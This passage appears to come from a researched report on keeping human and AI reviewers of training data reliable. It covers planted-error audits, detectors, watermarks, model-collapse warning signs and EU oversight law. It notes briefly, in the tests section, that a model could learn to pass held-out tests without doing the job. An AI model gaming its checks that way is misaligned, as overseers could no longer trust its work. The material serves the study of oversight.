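planted errors in each period, where $\bar b$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. A rise from 30% to 50% takes about 93 planted errors per period. A rise to 40% takes about 356, and a rise to 35% takes nearly 1,400.

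If a reviewer checks 60 items a day and one in twenty is planted, she needs 31 working days to check 93 planted items. Pooling a team's results is faster, but one person's decline may then not show in the average.

The result also depends on which errors the developer plants. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted ratings that were 2 points off and 55% of those that were 4 points off. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found the same tendency in AI systems that reviewed scientific papers. The developer therefore has to keep the mix of errors the same from one period to the next.

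Missing content is especially hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study did not count false alarms, and nobody knows how closely its errors resemble those in real papers.

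Planted mistakes can also help estimate how many real ones remain. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of 60 real papers, it reported 316 possible mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. If the checker finds real mistakes as easily as planted ones, the 60 papers contain about 438 mistakes, of which it missed about 175. The number missed would be higher if real mistakes are harder to find than planted ones.

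Reviewers who know about planted errors may change how they work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up nine lines of a draft. It was told that each look-up took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common. If people react the same way, planting errors in 5% of items could make them more careful, but their measured detection rate would then be better than their usual one. People may react less, though, as the participants in the greenhouse gas experiment did.

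### Cheaper measures

A test without AI measures how well a reviewer can find errors, and planting errors in her daily work measures how many she catches there. Suppose she catches 70% of errors in the test and 50% of equally hard ones at work. The 20-point gap then comes from attention or effort, not from lost skill. The developer needs new items of the same difficulty for each test, since the reviewer may remember the old ones.

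Review time is easy to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that don't get longer when the work gets more complex. Either can mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But annotators also get faster with practice, and reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent slightly longer on programs that misled them more. Approval rates are no better a guide, since in the simple model they can stay constant while accuracy collapses.

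For work without an answer key, the developer can have a reviewer rate old items again. In the Duke University study of research ideas, one person's rating of one idea had to change by about 4.4 points to show a real change of opinion. If the inconsistency is independent from item to item, the detectable average change over $k$ repeated items is

$$\frac{4.4}{\sqrt{k}}$$

which is about 1 point for 20 items.

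Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully, for example by leaving an item open for five minutes before approving it.

### What agreement can prove

High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy even when no model has influenced them. Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions and agree on 90% of them. On the other 10%, exactly one reviewer is right. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

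Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it proves that there are errors. If the two agree on only 60% of questions, their average accuracy can be at most 80%, whatever the right answers are. High agreement doesn't prove that there are few errors, because reviewers can all miss the same things, as Litvak's AI reviewers did when none of them noticed any of the seven omissions.

### Warning signs inside the model

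A developer can also look for signs of trouble in the model itself. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, describes a phase in which a model's predictions become narrower while its score on test data stays level or improves. To detect it, Zhang gives every generation the same fixed set of prompts and measures the entropy of its predictions,

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

averaged over the prompts, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is high when the model considers many continuations plausible. A second measure, representation drift, tracks how far the model's internal encoding of the same prompts moves between generations, and shrinks as the model narrows.

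In five runs with a small model trained on children's stories, a warning came before visible collapse every time, by a median of two generations. Zhang counted a warning when entropy fell below half its starting value, and also used drift where entropy was ambiguous. Collapse counted as visible once perplexity had risen permanently to more than five times its lowest value so far, though most developers would react well before that point.

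A run with GPT-2 shows how much the thresholds matter. Half the starting entropy is 1.74.

| Generation | Entropy, unregulated | Perplexity, unregulated | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

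In the unregulated run, entropy crossed the threshold in generation 4 and perplexity reached five times its minimum in generation 7. By those definitions, the warning came three generations before collapse, but perplexity had already doubled by generation 4. With 10% real text, entropy crossed the threshold in generation 2 and the model never collapsed, so the warning was a false alarm.

Collapse may be easier to repair if it is detected early. Zhang took models from four generations of one collapsing run and briefly trained them on a mix with 0.5% real data. The models from generations 2 and 4 recovered to perplexities of 64 and 57, but those from generations 6 and 8 recovered only to 92 and 124. With 10% real data and four times as much training, all four recovered to about 40.

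Zhang also used entropy to decide how much synthetic data each generation should get. This prevented collapse and ended at a perplexity of 11.9, but a constant synthetic share of 27%, which matched the average amount, did better, ending at 10.9. Zhang replies that a developer wouldn't know the right constant in advance. That is fair, but a constant 50% also prevented collapse, so the share did not have to be very precise in this experiment.

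Low entropy is an ambiguous sign, because a model also becomes more certain when it learns the right answer. And a model that always sets the leap-day renewal to 1 March may not have lost any entropy on the prompts.

Average scores can hide another kind of loss, a decline in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a Llama model's individual skills from which school mathematics problems it got right and wrong. After training on accumulated synthetic data, the model got better at problems about money, which it was already good at, and worse at algebra and problems about time and scheduling, where it was weak. Generating exercises for the weak skills worked better than the other methods the researchers tried, but a stronger outside model checked the answers, so the improvement did not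 come from the training loop alone.

### Finding machine-written text

If a developer can tell which texts a model wrote, it can give them less weight. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector that gives each text $i$ a probability $d_i$ of being machine-written. They then drew the training set at random from the pool, with each text's chance proportional to

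$$(1-d_i)^s$$

where $s\ge1$ sets how strongly the detector's verdict counts. No text could appear more than ten times.

They tested this over ten generations of fine-tuning GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on Wikipedia articles, using training pools in which a third to a half of the text was human-written. Perplexity ended 1.5% to 26% lower than without the weighting, depending on the model and settings. When half of the pool was human-written, models trained with the weighting did better than models trained on the human half alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

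The detector was 94.8% accurate on familiar kinds of text, but 86.1% accurate on subjects it had not seen, with machine text from GPT-4. Suppose it misclassifies 14% of human texts and 14% of machine texts, and that 10% of a collection is machine-written. Deleting everything it flags would cut the machine-written share to under 2%, but about three fifths of the deleted texts would be human. Reweighting is gentler because a doubtful text can still be selected.

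Detection was probably easier in this experiment than it would be with text from a current model. Small models wrote the synthetic text, and without the weights their output became easier to recognise as it degenerated. A detector also doesn't measure accuracy, so it would penalise a correct explanation if a model wrote it.

*SynthSentry* scores whole collections instead of single texts. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences run out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance of these measurements $f$ from those of text known to predate generative AI:

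$$\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the older text and $\Sigma$ describes how its measurements vary together.

In small tests, the chance that a machine-written document scored higher than a human one ranged from 81% to 97%, depending on which model had written it. A naive threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections flagged 21% of those made of legal, clinical or encyclopaedic text. Setting the threshold from a separate sample reduced this to about 4%. But most of these "human" texts came from templates, and real contracts and medical notes vary more.

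Screening a billion tokens also took at least 3,674 hours on one processor core without the usual speedups. The tests included no text from models trained over several generations, so they can't show whether the score tracks collapse. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring three quarters of a small collection, they deleted some of the facts the model was supposed to learn. Screening could also remove human writing with a limited vocabulary, such as plain-language guides and texts by non-native speakers.

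### Watermarks, provenance records and archives

A watermark makes detection easier by marking the text as the model writes it. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, each token determines a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and the model slightly favours green for the next token. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, human text of $T$ tokens contains about $T/2$ green ones. The detector computes

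$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

from the actual number $G$. With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2, which would happen by chance in about one human text in 90,000.

That error rate is far lower than a detector's, but the method works only if the company that runs the model takes part and lets others test for the mark. Rewording can remove the mark, and anyone who runs an openly published model can switch the marking off. Code is also harder to mark than prose, because the programming language often allows only one next token.

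A provenance record shows where an item came from and who checked it. For the leap-day fix, it could show that an agent wrote the code, that the maintainer merged it after twenty seconds, and that the only relevant test checked for a crash. A developer could then give the merge little weight, and remove the fix from the training data after a customer complained. But the record has to stay with the item, and it is usually lost when someone copies a text into a new page. Its accuracy also depends on the person or program that fills it in.

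Text archived before generative AI doesn't have to be screened with an AI detector, and the methods above depend on such text as a reference. But these archives lack newer facts and contain their authors' mistakes, and in fields such as medicine a large enough collection may not exist.

### What fresh human data can replace

In the simple model, if a tenth of every training set is new, correct human work, output settles at 47% correct even when the reviewer can't tell right from wrong ($a=b$). More generally, if the share of such work is $g$, the correct share of the next model's output is

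$$q_{\text{next}}=(1-m)\big[(1-g)\,q+g\big]$$

Setting $q_{\text{next}}$ equal to $q$ gives the steady state

$$q^*=\frac{(1-m)\,g}{1-(1-m)(1-g)}$$

| Fresh human share $g$ | Correct share of output at $m=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% |

The theorems on mixing real data show that a small supply can prevent total collapse, but in this example it still leaves most output wrong. Human work would have to make up 63% of every training set to reach the 85% that a reviewer with $b=0.3$ achieves without any fresh data, so good review can replace a lot of human writing.

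If 24% of the supposedly fresh data were undeclared output from the model itself, a nominal 10% share of fresh data would really be 7.6%, and the steady state would fall from 47% to 41%.

### Tests, proofs and experiments

Outside checks can make up for a weak reviewer. Suppose $b$ has risen to 0.8, which gives a steady state of 10%. If tests then catch half of the wrong items before the reviewer sees them, the combined false acceptance rate falls to 0.4 and the steady state rises to 82%. This assumes the tests catch half of every kind of error. A weak test suite may catch every crash but no wrong dates, and the wrong dates then build up as hidden errors.

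A developer can reduce the problem by having someone write tests from the shop's terms before any agent sees the task. The developer can also keep some of those tests out of training so that no model learns to pass them without doing the job. But tests can make people less careful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents assumed code was correct because it passed its tests.

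A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises in every case, which no set of tests can do. But somebody has to translate the requirement into formal language, and the translation may be incomplete. For example, a proof that the billing program always returns a valid date would still hold if the program wrongly returned 1 March, because 1 March is a valid date.

Experiments test claims against the world, so they can correct errors that every person and model shares. But they are slow and sometimes mislead. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 treatments, of which 50 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of giving a positive result for a treatment that works and a 5% chance for one that doesn't. The trials would give positive results for 40 treatments that work and about 48 that don't. A developer that trained the model on all of these results without first repeating the trials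 would teach it more false results than true ones.

None of these checks can settle a question of value, such as how a hospital should weigh privacy against speed. An experiment can measure what patients prefer, but someone still has to decide whether their preferences are the right standard. The outside reference for such questions has to be people who have not adopted the model's answers.

### Keeping reviewers skilled

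Selecting and training good reviewers takes a lot of work. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, needed people who could correct an AI's detailed descriptions of videos. They accepted only applicants with experience in fields such as film-making, gave them six exams on more than 150 videos, and chose the top 3% of over 600, or about 18 people. Each then had a month of paid training, for a total of about one and a half person-years before anyone corrected a description for the data set. Those promoted to the correcting job first studied 100 model examples.

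The most accurate annotators became second reviewers, who checked every correction. Annotators earned a bonus for work without errors, and second reviewers for the errors they fixed. A model trained on the checked corrections picked the better of two descriptions 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on the unchecked ones. When Cen and colleagues inserted mistakes into the corrections, the model was right 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The test data had gone through the same second check, which may have favoured the model trained on checked corrections, but the gap is large.

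To preserve skill after training, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. If AI makes an annotator three times as fast and she works without it one day in ten, her output falls by about 7%. But she gets practice, the developer can see how well she does alone, and the work from that day is fresh human data.

Other proposals include moving people between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, and barring people from approving output they benefit from. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the model's, which prevents anchoring and shows later what they thought unaided. But they may keep that first judgement even when the AI could have helped. In *EduPanel*, experts revised 17% of their own ratings where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong.

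Researchers have tested some of these measures on people, mostly on tasks that only resemble the review of training data.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | *EduPanel* measured experts' catch rate with them, but not whether they keep people alert |
| A second reviewer | Better training results in the study by Cen and colleagues |
| A bonus for accuracy | No meaningful effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues; part of a larger package for Cen and colleagues |
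| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | No clear difference in later skill in Trattner's study of health claims |
| Unaided practice | Linked to more improvement in the puzzle experiments by Wu, Belem and colleagues, without random assignment of how much people practised |
| Rotation and enforced breaks | Mitchell and colleagues propose them but do not test them |

Workers may also resist. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like a system less when it makes them rely on it less.

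### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for containing little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

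The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Because Article 14 concerns systems in use, it does not in itself cover the annotators and maintainers whose verdicts train a general-purpose model.
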